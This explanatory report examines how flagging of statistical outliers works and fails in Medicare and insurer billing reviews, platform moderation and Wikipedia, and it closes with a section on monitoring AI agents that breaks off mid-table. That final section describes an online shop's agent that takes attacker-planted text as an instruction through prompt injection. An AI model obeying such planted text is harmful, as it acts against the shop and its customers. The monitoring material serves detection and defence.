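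Patients who depend on opioids need continuing care whether or not their doctor is guilty. The CDC runs a program that warns state health departments before the authorities act against a prescriber, so that the departments can help patients find treatment. A regulator can also let a doctor keep treating existing patients under supervision during an investigation, unless the alleged conduct is so dangerous that letting the doctor continue would put them at greater risk.

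## Medical billing: payment cuts and suspensions triggered by unusual claims

Insurers compare doctors' bills much as regulators compare doctors' prescriptions, and they can cut a flagged doctor's income before anyone reads a patient's notes. Medicare pays more than a billion claims a year to over 1.4 million providers, according to GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026). A claim gives the diagnosis and a code for each service but usually not the notes, so it seldom shows whether the patient needed or received the service. Medicare generally checks the medical records behind fewer than 1% of claims before paying.

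### How investigators search claims data

One way to overbill is to charge for a longer or more difficult visit than took place. US doctors choose a code for each office visit according to either the time they spent that day or the difficulty of the medical decisions. For patients the practice already knows, Cigna's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2025), one of the insurer's payment policies, gives these levels:

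| Level | Minutes | Medical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10–19 | Straightforward |
| 3 | 20–29 | Low complexity |
| 4 | 30–39 | Moderate complexity |
| 5 | 40–54 | High complexity |

*Downcoding* means that a payer reimburses a visit at a lower level than the doctor billed. Hardy (2026) explains in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?* that this may cost the practice only $15 to $75 per claim. But a doctor who bills 1,000 visits a year one level too high could gain $15,000 to $75,000 without any single claim looking odd. Analysts therefore compare each doctor's share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 with that of peers. A doctor with sicker patients will also have a high share.

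Medicare's investigators look for sudden changes in billing volume too. In 2023 and 2024, 15 equipment suppliers allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients did not need and never received. The alleged fraudsters had bought companies that already had permission to bill, and claims then jumped. CMS suspended payments and says it stopped more than 99% of the money. Claims can also jump for legitimate reasons, such as the spread of a seasonal illness.

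A few checks need no comparison with peers. If a provider bills for more than 24 hours of care in one day, an unusual case mix can't explain it.

Analysts can also train a model on past offenders, such as those on the federal list of providers excluded from Medicare and other public programs. *Characteristics of Physicians Excluded From US Medicare and State Public Insurance Programs* (Chen, Blumenthal and Jena, 2018) counted 2,222 physicians excluded between 2007 and 2017, or 0.29% of the total. With so few offenders, a model that labeled every doctor honest would be right 99.7% of the time without identifying any offenders.

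The list is also a poor measure of billing fraud because it includes doctors excluded for illegal prescribing and other crimes. Exclusion rates differ by specialty, from 1.4 per 1,000 radiologists to 4.4 per 1,000 family doctors and 4.7 per 1,000 psychiatrists. These differences may partly reflect whom investigators chose to examine. Chen and colleagues note that many regions with high exclusion rates had strike forces, which the federal government had set up where Medicare billing was unusually high. A model trained on these exclusions may therefore partly reproduce an earlier search for outliers.

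### Claims that resemble another specialty's

Another method is to train a program to predict a doctor's specialty from the services billed, then flag doctors whose actual specialty differs from the prediction. A family doctor who bills like a dermatologist may be charging for skin procedures that never took place, or may be the only doctor in the area who removes moles.

In an invented example, 1,000 family doctors include 40 who legitimately do a lot of skin work and five who bill for skin procedures they never performed. The program misclassifies 36 of the 40 as dermatologists, along with four of the five fraudulent billers and 1% of the other 955. It therefore flags about 50 doctors, only 8% of whom billed fraudulently. The method would also miss a doctor who billed for ordinary family-practice visits that never happened, because those claims would fit the doctor's registered specialty.

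Medicare's contractors try to prevent such errors when they build their models. They told GAO that medical coders and health professionals help them distinguish signs of fraud from "more innocuous variation". This help should remove the false alarms that an expert can foresee, but GAO's report gives no false-alarm rate for any specialty or for the models as a whole. CMS assesses each model in its Fraud Prevention System partly by the penalties that follow from its leads, so a payment suspension can count in a model's favor even if the provider later turns out to be honest.

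Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much fraud there is in Medicare, so the share of flags that are correct can't be calculated from a base rate. CMS put improper payments in traditional Medicare at $28.83 billion for fiscal 2025, but that total includes underpayments and payments with missing information, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*.

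### Cigna's policy of October 2025

On October 1, 2025, the US health insurer Cigna introduced a policy of downcoding some level 4 and 5 office visits and consultations without first reading the medical records. Pierce reports in *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* that Cigna had first planned to apply the policy to every doctor and expected it to affect about 3% of eligible claims. After the Texas Medical Association objected, Cigna said it would apply the policy only to doctors who consistently bill higher levels than their peers.

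Cigna selects these doctors using 12 months of claims, focusing on those who often bill high levels for diagnoses that are not usually complicated. It then screens their claims and pays for the next level down when the main diagnosis and other details do not seem to justify the level billed. *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (Cantrell, 2025) lists "earache" and "sore throat" among Cigna's sample diagnoses, so a level 4 visit for an earache might earn the doctor a level 3 payment.

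A Cigna spokesperson told Becker's ASC Review (*What's new with Cigna?*) that the policy was for codes "being inappropriately billed as a higher level". AHIP, the insurers' trade group, similarly defended downcoding programs in general, saying that they affect a "small subset of outlier physicians", according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025). Reading the records for every visit would cost insurers a great deal, but a doctor who overbills by one level each time can collect a large sum in small amounts.

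### Why 97% is not an accuracy rate

Cigna estimated that more than 97% of clinicians who bill level 4 and 5 visits, and almost 99% of all clinicians in its network, would be unaffected by the policy. These percentages don't measure how many of the affected clinicians billed correctly.

Imagine 10,000 doctors who bill such visits, 300 of whom Cigna selects.

| | Selection mostly right | Selection mostly wrong |
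|---|---|---|
| Selected doctors who overbill | 270 | 60 |
| Selected doctors who bill correctly | 30 | 240 |
| Doctors unaffected | 97% | 97% |

The share of visits affected could also be larger than 3%. If the selected doctors each bill twice as many high-level visits as other doctors, they account for about 6% of such visits, though Cigna would not necessarily reduce all of them.

To measure accuracy, Cigna could have independent coders blind-review a mix of downcoded claims and claims from unselected doctors. It should sample claims rather than doctors, because a doctor can code one visit correctly and the next wrongly.

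### What the doctors objected to

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the coding rules that Cigna said it was enforcing. In a letter to the insurer, the AMA (2025) pointed out that under those rules the final diagnosis does not by itself determine how complex a visit was. A doctor may need a long examination to establish that a worrying symptom is harmless. If a patient with diabetes has severe ear pain and the doctor spends 35 minutes ruling out a dangerous infection, the main diagnosis on the claim may be only "earache", but the time alone qualifies the visit as level 4.

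Cigna told the Texas doctors that it would review each claim individually. The AMA objected that this review uses the claim rather than the medical record, and only the record can show how long the visit took or how hard the decisions were.

In a related argument, family doctors said they often deal with several chronic illnesses in one visit, along with a patient's mental health and social needs, and that the main diagnosis describes only part of that work. Rheumatologists expect to bill many visits at the top two levels because their patients have complicated diseases and take drugs that need careful management. Comparing rheumatologists only with one another would account for most of that, but Cigna had not disclosed exactly what triggers a reduction. The ear, nose and throat surgeons' academy, whose members see many patients with the two sample diagnoses, asked Cigna to review the policy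 before it took effect (AAO-HNS, 2025). The radiologists' college, ACR, expected the policy to have little effect on radiologists.

The internists' organization, ACP (2025), warned that doctors might bill complex visits at too low a level to avoid trouble. That would lower the peer average and make doctors who still bill correctly look more extreme.

The AMA proposed that Cigna request records only from doctors whose coding differs greatly from that of their peers. It opposed requiring records with every claim, which it thought would waste everyone's time. Under its proposal, Cigna would read the records before reducing a payment, then explain each reduction and how to appeal it. Both sides accept that being an outlier can justify a review, but they disagree about whether Cigna may reduce a payment before that review.

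Under the AMA's proposal, doctors whose claims are unusual but legitimate would still have to keep sending records. An insurer could reduce that burden by reading a random sample of each doctor's files and, if the coding was sound, exempting the doctor from further checks for a year.

### Appeals and the 80% rule

A doctor can send Cigna the notes for a downcoded visit and ask it to restore the payment, then appeal if Cigna refuses. When the policy began, doctors had to fax the notes. Hardy observes that preparing an appeal often costs a practice more than the payment it would recover. Some insurers also record downcoding as an ordinary contractual adjustment, so a practice may not notice the cut.

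The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose an insurer wrongly reduces 400 of 1,000 claims, and doctors appeal 40 and win 36. The insurer has reversed only 3.6% of its decisions, although 40% were wrong. The 90% success rate on appeal overstates the error rate, because doctors tend to appeal their best cases.

Cigna also offers an exemption. According to Cantrell, a doctor with at least five downcoded claims can ask for one, but Pierce reports that the doctor must first have appealed five decisions. Cigna reviews the notes for some of the doctor's claims and grants the exemption if the doctor billed at least 80% of the reduced claims correctly. It later checks whether the doctor still qualifies.

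This standard is demanding because it applies to the claims that Cigna's screen flagged as suspicious. A doctor who billed 79% of them correctly would not qualify, even though Cigna would have been wrong about most of them.

The result also depends on how many files Cigna reads. With five files, a doctor who is right about 90% of the reduced claims has an 8% chance of failing, while one who is right about only 60% has a 34% chance of passing. With 50 files, both chances are about 1% or less.

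### Where downcoding stands in late 2026

Cigna paused the policy in California after the state's medical association asked regulators whether it was legal. Maryland's insurance regulator fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop automatic downcoding, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. ASP RCM Solutions, a billing company, dates the order to March 13, 2026, and describes it as the first state enforcement action against the recent wave of downcoding programs. At $40 a visit, the fine equals the savings from 2,000 downcoded claims, so the order probably matters more to Cigna.

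Aetna began a similar program on the same day as Cigna, and Humana expanded its own in 2025, Oncology Practice Management reports. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas started one on July 1, 2026, that lets doctors submit medical records, according to TSPP's *BCBSTX Implements New E/M Downcoding Policy as Physician Concerns Grow Nationally*.

On the same day, an Indiana law took effect that forbids insurers to downcode a claim using only an automated tool, without reviewing the patient's record (Physicians Practice, *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back*, 2026). Insurers in Indiana must also tell doctors when they downcode a claim, may not downcode based on the diagnosis alone, and must let doctors appeal claims in batches, according to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026). Batching makes small claims more practical to appeal. If an appeal costs $50 to prepare and recovers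 $30, filing it loses money, but one appeal covering 20 similar claims could recover $600.

Illinois distinguishes most clearly between flagging a claim and deciding to downcode it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0568* lets insurers use automation to identify claims that may deserve a lower code, but forbids them to downcode a claim by an automated process that bypasses the information the doctor supplied. The law applies to policies from 2028, so for now a doctor's protection depends largely on the state.

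### Medicare's payment suspensions

Medicare uses analytics mainly to choose which providers to investigate, and CMS officials say the agency can't deny an individual claim based on analytics alone. Contractors triage the leads the analytics produce, then may interview patients, visit offices and read records. But CMS can suspend payments during the investigation if it finds a credible allegation of fraud. During a suspension, it continues to process the provider's claims but withholds the money.

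CMS has used this power more often since 2025, as it moved from what it calls "pay and chase" to "stop and caught". The table combines figures from GAO and from CMS's *Crushing Fraud* and *Crushing Fraud Q1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Suspensions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2022–2024 | 1,160 | $2.6 billion in estimated payments prevented |
| 2025 | 537 | $5.7 billion on hold at the end of the year |
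| January–March 2026 | 327 | $187 million suspended |

The amounts can't be added together because they measure different things. The first is partly a projection of what providers would have collected if CMS had not acted, and the second may include money held since earlier years. None of them is a total of proven fraud.

The clearest evidence about outcomes comes from a team of analysts, investigators and lawyers that CMS set up in March 2025. That year its work led CMS to suspend more than $1.8 billion in payments to 249 providers, and CMS later revoked the billing privileges of 127 of them, or 51%. CMS can revoke privileges without a conviction. It does not report what happened to the other 122 providers, some of whom may still be under investigation and others of whom may have been honest. If every revocation was justified, the team was right about at least 51% of the suspended providers.

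CMS investigated 600 laboratories and suspended payments to 185 of them, stopping more than $500 million in potentially fraudulent payments, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS touts blocking $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments*. These figures do not show how many of the 185 had committed fraud.

In some cases the evidence goes well beyond unusual volume. In September 2026, CMS barred 11 equipment suppliers from billing Medicare's private and drug plans because of $3.4 billion in alleged fraud. CMS said their conduct included billing for equipment for dead patients and supplying people who had never asked for it, as TechTarget's *Medical supply companies banned in $3.4B fraud takedown* (2026) reports.

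Hospices are harder to judge. More than 200 of the suspensions in early 2026 were of hospices and home health agencies in California. Investigators had found groups of sham hospices registered at one address under different suite numbers. But honest hospices also need little office space, because their staff often care for patients at home. A shared address is a good reason to visit and check whether the hospice has nurses and patients.

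Neither CMS report gives the number of suspensions lifted after the agency cleared a provider, so the number of honest providers caught is unknown. *Medicare Payment Suspensions Are Reshaping Provider Risk in 2026* (Nelson and Beades, 2026) warns that CMS can freeze payments because of analytics, gaps in documentation and apparent billing anomalies, without proof of fraud. Nelson and Beades are lawyers writing for a firm's website, and their general warning is weaker evidence than a documented case. *Hospice's Bad Reputation Amid Fraud Crisis Will Hurt Patients, Industry Experts Warn* (Udesky, 2026) reports that researchers and providers accept that the hospice industry needs to change but fear that overly harsh rules could put patients at risk.

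A suspension can also affect a provider's other income. In December 2025, CMS began sharing the names of suspended providers with the insurers that cover patients' share of Medicare bills. Before then, some of these insurers had kept paying the catheter suppliers. Insurers are not allowed to refuse payment solely because CMS has suspended a provider.

In November 2026, CMS proposed a rule that would make it easier to deny or revoke Medicare enrollment for providers suspected of fraud, according to *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026).

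### AI screening before treatment

Medicare also began a trial in 2026 called WISeR, in which companies use AI and data analytics to help decide whether to approve selected services in advance. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that the companies carry out medical reviews and that Medicare rewards them for reducing unnecessary spending. Reviewing services in advance avoids paying for them and then trying to recover the money. But a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without treatment, and the companies have a financial reason to refuse. Someone without a share in the savings should therefore check a sample of their refusals.

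CMS relies on older kinds of machine learning to find fraud. GAO reported in March 2026 that neither Medicare nor the private insurers it interviewed used generative AI for this purpose. Some interviewees worried that it would invent results. In late 2025, CMS held a competition for fraud-detection systems whose reasoning investigators can check, which drew more than 250 entries.

### Paying first or stopping payment

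Medicare may never recover money it pays before investigating, because a fraudulent company can spend it or disappear. But an honest provider still has to pay staff and rent while its payments are suspended. Suppose a hospice spends $280,000 a month, gets nearly all its income from Medicare and has $400,000 in reserve. A full suspension would exhaust the reserve in about six weeks, perhaps long before the investigation ended.

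Let *p* be the probability that the provider is committing fraud, *L* the money lost for good if the payer pays a fraudulent provider, and *H* the harm if it stops paying an honest one. Stopping payment does less expected harm when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*,

which means when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *L*). The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Case | *L* | *H* | Stop payment if *p* exceeds |
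|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment supplier that suddenly bills $10 million | $9 million | $500,000 | 5% |
| Hospice that would have to close | $700,000 | $1.5 million | 68% |
| Established doctor with 500 disputed visits at $40 each | $2,000 | $20,000 | 91% |

The argument for stopping payment first is much stronger for a catheter scheme than for an ordinary practice that bills many level 4 visits. The catheter supplier could vanish with the money, so even a modest suspicion justifies a pause. The doctor will probably still be billing next year, and the insurer can deduct most overpayments from later payments. If the insurer stops payment first, an honest doctor who can't afford to appeal 500 claims loses the full $20,000.

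This calculation leaves out the cost of reading records, which is the insurers' main reason for relying on the claim. An insurer could reduce that cost by reading 30 of the 500 files. The calculation also treats payment as all or nothing, although CMS may suspend payments in part. CMS could withhold enough of the hospice's payments to limit the loss from fraud while leaving enough to pay the nurses until investigators have visited.

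## Content moderation: unusual accounts, editors and ways of writing

Like insurers, social media companies act on unusual figures before anyone investigates, but they do it to far more people. They look for two things that users often confuse: accounts that behave unlike others and posts that break a rule. A deviation-based monitor flags the accounts, for example because they post hundreds of times a day or share a device or network address with thousands of others. The posts are flagged under conduct-based rules, such as bans on nudity or on praising terrorists. A program that flags a medical photograph under the nudity ban has misclassified the post, regardless of whether the account is unusual.

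Users who are wrongly flagged need different evidence depending on the mistake. Someone flagged for posting too fast has to show that a person runs the account, while a doctor flagged for posting a medical photograph has to show that the photograph is medical. A user told only that the account is suspended can't tell which evidence to send.

### How behavior becomes a score

The simplest behavioral check is a speed limit. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, caps how quickly an account can post or take other actions, according to its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). The cap is meant to stop bots, which are accounts run by software.

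More elaborate detectors combine several signs. Suppose a model starts every account at −4. It adds 2 for more than 100 posts a day, 1.5 for posting at all hours, 1.5 for an account less than a month old and 1 for a missing profile picture. It then converts the total *t* into a probability that the account is a bot, using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). An account with none of these signs scores 2%, and one with all four scores 88%. A volunteer who opens an account to relay flood warnings day and night has the first three signs and scores 73%. A detector that flags every account above 70% would flag the volunteer along with spammers.

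Real detectors learn their weights from accounts that people have labeled. The best known in social science was Botometer, a public tool for Twitter (now X) that used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, contacts, timing and language. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) explain in *Botometer 101* that such tools matter because deceptive bots can manipulate debates about elections and public health. Botometer compared each account with both known bots and known humans, so it was not a pure peer comparison, but it could still mistake a person for a bot if its training data included few people like them.

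### Politicians who looked like bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. These included 516 German and 502 US politicians, 955 openly declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's makers had labeled. A program collected each account's score every day for three months in 2019.

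Botometer gave each account a score from 0 to 1, and researchers chose their own cutoff. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser examined a strict cutoff of 0.76 that an earlier study had used, and assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. The table converts their results into flags per 1,000 accounts.

| | All the test accounts | German politicians and declared bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged, out of 150 | 30 | 15 |
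| Humans flagged, out of 850 | about 21 | about 48 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 41% | 76% |

Botometer flagged only 5% to 6% of the German politicians. Three-quarters of the flags in that comparison were still wrong, because humans far outnumbered bots and the tool missed nine bots in ten. If bots made up 5% of accounts instead of 15%, about 70% of the flags in the first column would be wrong.

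Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found that most had been inactive during the test, so the tool had little data to work with. Only one showed any automation, because she had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too. A detector that gave no score to accounts with so little recent activity would have avoided most of these false alarms.

The earlier study counted 9.9% of the followers of German parties as bots. If Botometer flagged ordinary Germans as often as it flagged their politicians, it would have reported more than 5% even with no bots among the followers. Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* gives higher error rates from a separate test, which wrongly flagged 12% of German members of parliament, 10% of a group of Nobel laureates and 33% of 396 employees of the news agency dpa. Journalists who post links to news at all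 hours may resemble an automated news feed.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer and acknowledged that version 4 performed better overall. Twitter's 2023 restrictions on data access stopped Botometer from scoring current activity. Platforms' own detectors also use device and network records that outside researchers never had, so Botometer's error rates don't apply to those detectors.

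### What appeals reveal about suspensions

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish how many posts and accounts they act against and how often they reverse those decisions. These figures are the best public evidence of platforms' mistakes. Meta's figures for Instagram in the EU cover January to June 2025.

| | Actions | Complaints | Restored | Restored, as share of complaints |
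|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed, all reasons | 43.7 million | 11.9 million | 4.6 million | 39% |
| – for "account integrity" | 37.2 million | 8.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% |
| – for fraud and deception | 171,000 | 89,000 | 45,000 | 50% |
| Posts removed | 14.3 million | 1.5 million | 559,000 | 37% |

The last row concerns content. The "account integrity" row probably includes most of the flags for behavior, but Meta doesn't break it down by type of evidence. Automated systems carried out more than 99% of those closures.

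Instagram restored about one account for every ten it closed. As with downcoded medical claims, appeals are only a rough guide to the number of mistakes. Meta points out that it sometimes restores things it was right to remove, and some of the complaints and restorations relate to closures before 2025. Even so, Instagram restored 4.6 million accounts in six months in one region, so it had locked out a very large number of people.

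Other figures depend on which decisions they count. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of EU users' appeals in the second half of 2025. For the same period, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, but that percentage includes the many decisions nobody appealed. TikTok removed about 112 million items, 93.8% of them automatically, so an error rate of 2.4% would mean about 2.5 million mistakes.

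An outside reviewer could provide a more independent estimate only if it saw the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that hears users' disputes under the DSA, had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 of these were within its remit. Platforms supplied the relevant post in fewer than 150 cases, and the centre overturned 35% of those suspensions. The sample is small, and it may be unrepresentative because the platforms decided which evidence to hand over. Meta supplied the post in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, according to MyJoyOnline. When a platform sends nothing, the centre rules for the user by default, but the platform doesn't have to comply.

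凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* investigation, describes the mistaken suspension of Camille and Calvin Hanson, who teach English online and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta marked their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception, and rejected their appeal a week later. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) adds that Meta did not identify an offending post. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether a program misclassified the lessons or flagged how the accounts behaved.

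Meta replied that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and find 10% more violations. It said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer wronged users, though. If Meta makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same.

In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation, expressed "due process concerns" about account bans (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, writes that users who appeal a wrongful ban often reach only another AI system. EU law forbids platforms from deciding such appeals by automated means alone. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of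 No Kings, a US protest movement, and then apologized. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, and that critics call this censorship. Known cases alone can't show whether these users lose their accounts more often than others.

Meta has since promised EU users easier ways to report posts and challenge its decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Making decisions easier to challenge doesn't make the first decision more accurate, and on December 4, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, judged that the problem of unjustified suspensions remained unsolved.

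### Flags on Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia publishes every edit and every reversal, so researchers can study how a flag changes what people do. Volunteers who check recent changes have long paid special attention to unregistered editors, whom the site identified by network address instead of a username. These editors do more damage on average, but many make good edits and face the same extra suspicion.

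TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a tool that places colored flags beside edits. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that an edit is damaging, and the tool flags the edit as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging when it passes one of three limits. Volunteers then decide whether to undo the edit. Because the flag rates the edit rather than the editor, it belongs with the content classifiers, unlike suspicion of unregistered editors.

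The study covered 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits that scored just below a limit with those just above it. The two sets should be almost equally damaging, so the flag probably causes any jump in reverts at the limit.

| Limit and type of editor | Reverted just below the limit | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
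| "Maybe damaging", registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging", unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging", registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging", registered without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging", registered with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, volunteers reverted edits by unregistered editors about two or three times as often as edits with similar scores by registered editors. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the flag narrowed that gap from 18 percentage points to about 6. Without information about an edit's quality, a volunteer has to rely on the editor's status to decide where to look. The flag also points to questionable edits by registered users that would otherwise have been missed.

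The gap narrowed because volunteers reverted many more edits by registered users, while reverts of unregistered editors also rose. To check whether the extra reverts were justified, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how often a third person undid a revert, a sign that the community thought it unfair. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" limit and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the highest one. The improvement is small, but it gives no sign that volunteers were reverting good edits just because they were flagged.

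The results for user pages were the opposite. A user page is a profile, and newcomers often lack one. At the lowest limit, the flag widened the gap between registered editors with and without a page from less than 2 points to almost 11. The scoring model was biased against editors without a page, and even more against unregistered ones, so its flags depended on more than the edit. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that the flag may replace some social clues and reinforce others.

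The study examined only edits close to the limits, so it can't show whether the tool made Wikipedia fairer overall. But edits just above the lowest limit, which was arbitrary, were about three times as likely to be reverted as nearly identical ones just below it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues prefer a list sorted by score, so that volunteers start with the worst edits and no edit gets extra attention for barely crossing a limit.

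### Dialects and specialist vocabulary

A classifier can penalize unusual writing even if it has no information about the writer. One cause is a shortage of harmless examples in the training data. Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, reported in 2018 that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but only 0.5% of all comments. A model trained on such data associates the word with abuse, so it may flag a man's plain statement that he is gay. They reduced the problem by adding harmless sentences that contained such words.

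The other cause is wrong labels in the training data. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Labelers had often marked harmless phrases in the dialect as offensive, and the models learned to do the same. Labelers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

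Specialists have a similar problem. Suppose that 2,000 of a million posts break the rules by praising an extremist group. Of these, 1,800 name the group, as do 998 of the other posts. A model trained on these posts would learn that a post naming the group has a 64% chance of breaking the rules. That rate is correct across the million posts, but a researcher who names the group in 500 posts a year and never praises it would have every one of those posts rated 64% likely to break the rules. Doctors who discuss addictive drugs and teachers who discuss sex have the same problem with other words.

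Appeal results are consistent with this explanation. When users appealed, Instagram restored 59% of posts removed for nudity, 52% of those removed under its rules on dangerous individuals and organizations, and 48% of those removed under its rules on restricted goods such as drugs, but only 21% of those removed for bullying and 16% for hateful conduct. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 61% of the removals it could review under rules on dangerous organizations and 65% of those under rules on restricted goods. The posts it found to be wrongly removed included health information. In one case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. Neither source gives the number of users who were doctors, artists or researchers.

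Accuracy also varies between languages. Meta later restored 22% of the Danish posts and 21% of the Dutch posts that its automated systems had acted against on Instagram, compared with 6% for Spanish and 7% for English. It had 23 reviewers for Danish and 3,045 for Spanish, but staffing can't be the whole explanation, because Maltese had one reviewer and a restoration rate of 9%. The rates may also differ because users appeal more readily in some countries. These figures are averages for whole languages, so moderation could be much less accurate for a particular dialect.

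Newer systems built on large language models can read a written policy and the surrounding conversation, so they depend less on single words. That should help a researcher who quotes propaganda to criticize it, but it helps less with a short post that gives no context. A platform could then consider who wrote the post, but this brings back the reliance on status that the Wikipedia flags reduced, and a scammer can claim to be a doctor. A platform that gives specialists more latitude should check their credentials first.

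### Abuse that appears only as a pattern

Platforms have a strong argument for monitoring behavior. Each account in a spam network may post something harmless, such as a link to a shop, so nobody could identify the network by reading one post, but the pattern across accounts can be obvious. Two unconnected people who each post ten times a day at random minutes will post in the same minute only about once every two weeks, so chance can't explain 300 accounts that share the same link in the same minute every day.

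Platforms also can't inspect every account by hand. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, which is about 12 million a day in the fourth quarter. If a reviewer needed one minute per account, checking that many would occupy about 25,000 people every day. Meta has around 40,000 people working on safety and security in total. Loosening every limit would also harm people. When users complained to Appeals Centre Europe that a platform had left up hate speech, the centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of the cases it reviewed.

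Legitimate groups also coordinate. Protesters agree to post at noon, fans share a new song within minutes of its release, and students at one school use the same network. A pattern can prove that accounts are connected without showing that they are fake or doing harm.

Testing a monitor before it can hurt anyone is sensible. Before Meta launches a new speed limit or classifier, it runs the system without acting on the results and has people check whom it would have flagged. It then tracks appeals and audits random samples of decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which relies on the company's own measurements, attributes a fall in mistakes to more targeted use of automation.

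### Delay, reduced reach, removal or suspension

When a flag is uncertain, the platform can choose among responses that do very different amounts of harm.

| Response | If the user is legitimate | If the user is an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Posts arrive late | Spam slows down, unless the abuser has many accounts |
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see the post, and the user may not know why | Some people still see it |
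| Removal | The user loses one post | The account can post again |
| Suspension | The user may lose contacts, photographs and income | The abuser has to start again with a new account |

Mistakes are hard to find when a platform demotes posts (shows them to fewer people) instead of removing them. In the first half of 2025, Instagram removed 1.7 million EU posts under its nudity rules and demoted another 1.8 million for the same kind of content. Users filed about 364,000 complaints about the removals and only 489 about the demotions. Meta reversed its decision in 59% of the removal complaints and 53% of the demotion complaints. Users may have complained less about demotions partly because demoted posts don't necessarily break a rule, but many probably never noticed the demotion. A platform that demotes posts therefore can't rely on appeals to measure its errors and has to check a random sample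 itself.

When an account's behavior is only odd, a short delay and a request for proof that a person runs it are usually enough. The check has to be quick because some posts, such as flood warnings, are useless the next day. Removal requires a specific post and a specific rule, which the platform should name so that the user can respond. Suspension makes sense for a network of evidently fake accounts or a user who keeps breaking the rules, as long as the platform keeps the data until any appeal is over. Meta told Camille Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review.

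## How monitors of AI agents define normal behavior

Companies now monitor AI agents much as platforms monitor accounts, but they can record far more about each agent. An agent is usually a language model connected to tools, such as a payment system, a web browser or a command line. It receives an instruction, calls a tool, takes in the result and calls another until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. The software around it can log every step, including the instruction that explains an odd action, whereas medical claims usually lack that kind of explanation.

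### From a log to a baseline

A useful log contains the instruction, each tool call, the data the agent read or changed, the times and the results. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such logs. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and has no formal standing as a standard. Each event identifies the agent and gives the time, the type of action and details such as a payment's amount and recipient. It also includes a digital signature and a fingerprint of the previous event, so that a missing event can be detected.

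None of the mandatory fields contains the user's instruction, so an analyst could see that an agent paid a new supplier without seeing that the user had told it to.

A monitor turns an agent's log into numbers, such as events per minute, the mix of actions, the number of different tools and the cost of each task. For payments, Sharif suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. The index is 1 if one supplier receives all the money, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten suppliers each receive a tenth. The baseline records the average and spread of each number.

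Sharif illustrates this with an online shop's agent that treats text planted by an attacker as an instruction (*prompt injection*).

| Measure | Baseline | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Events per minute | 8 | 30 |
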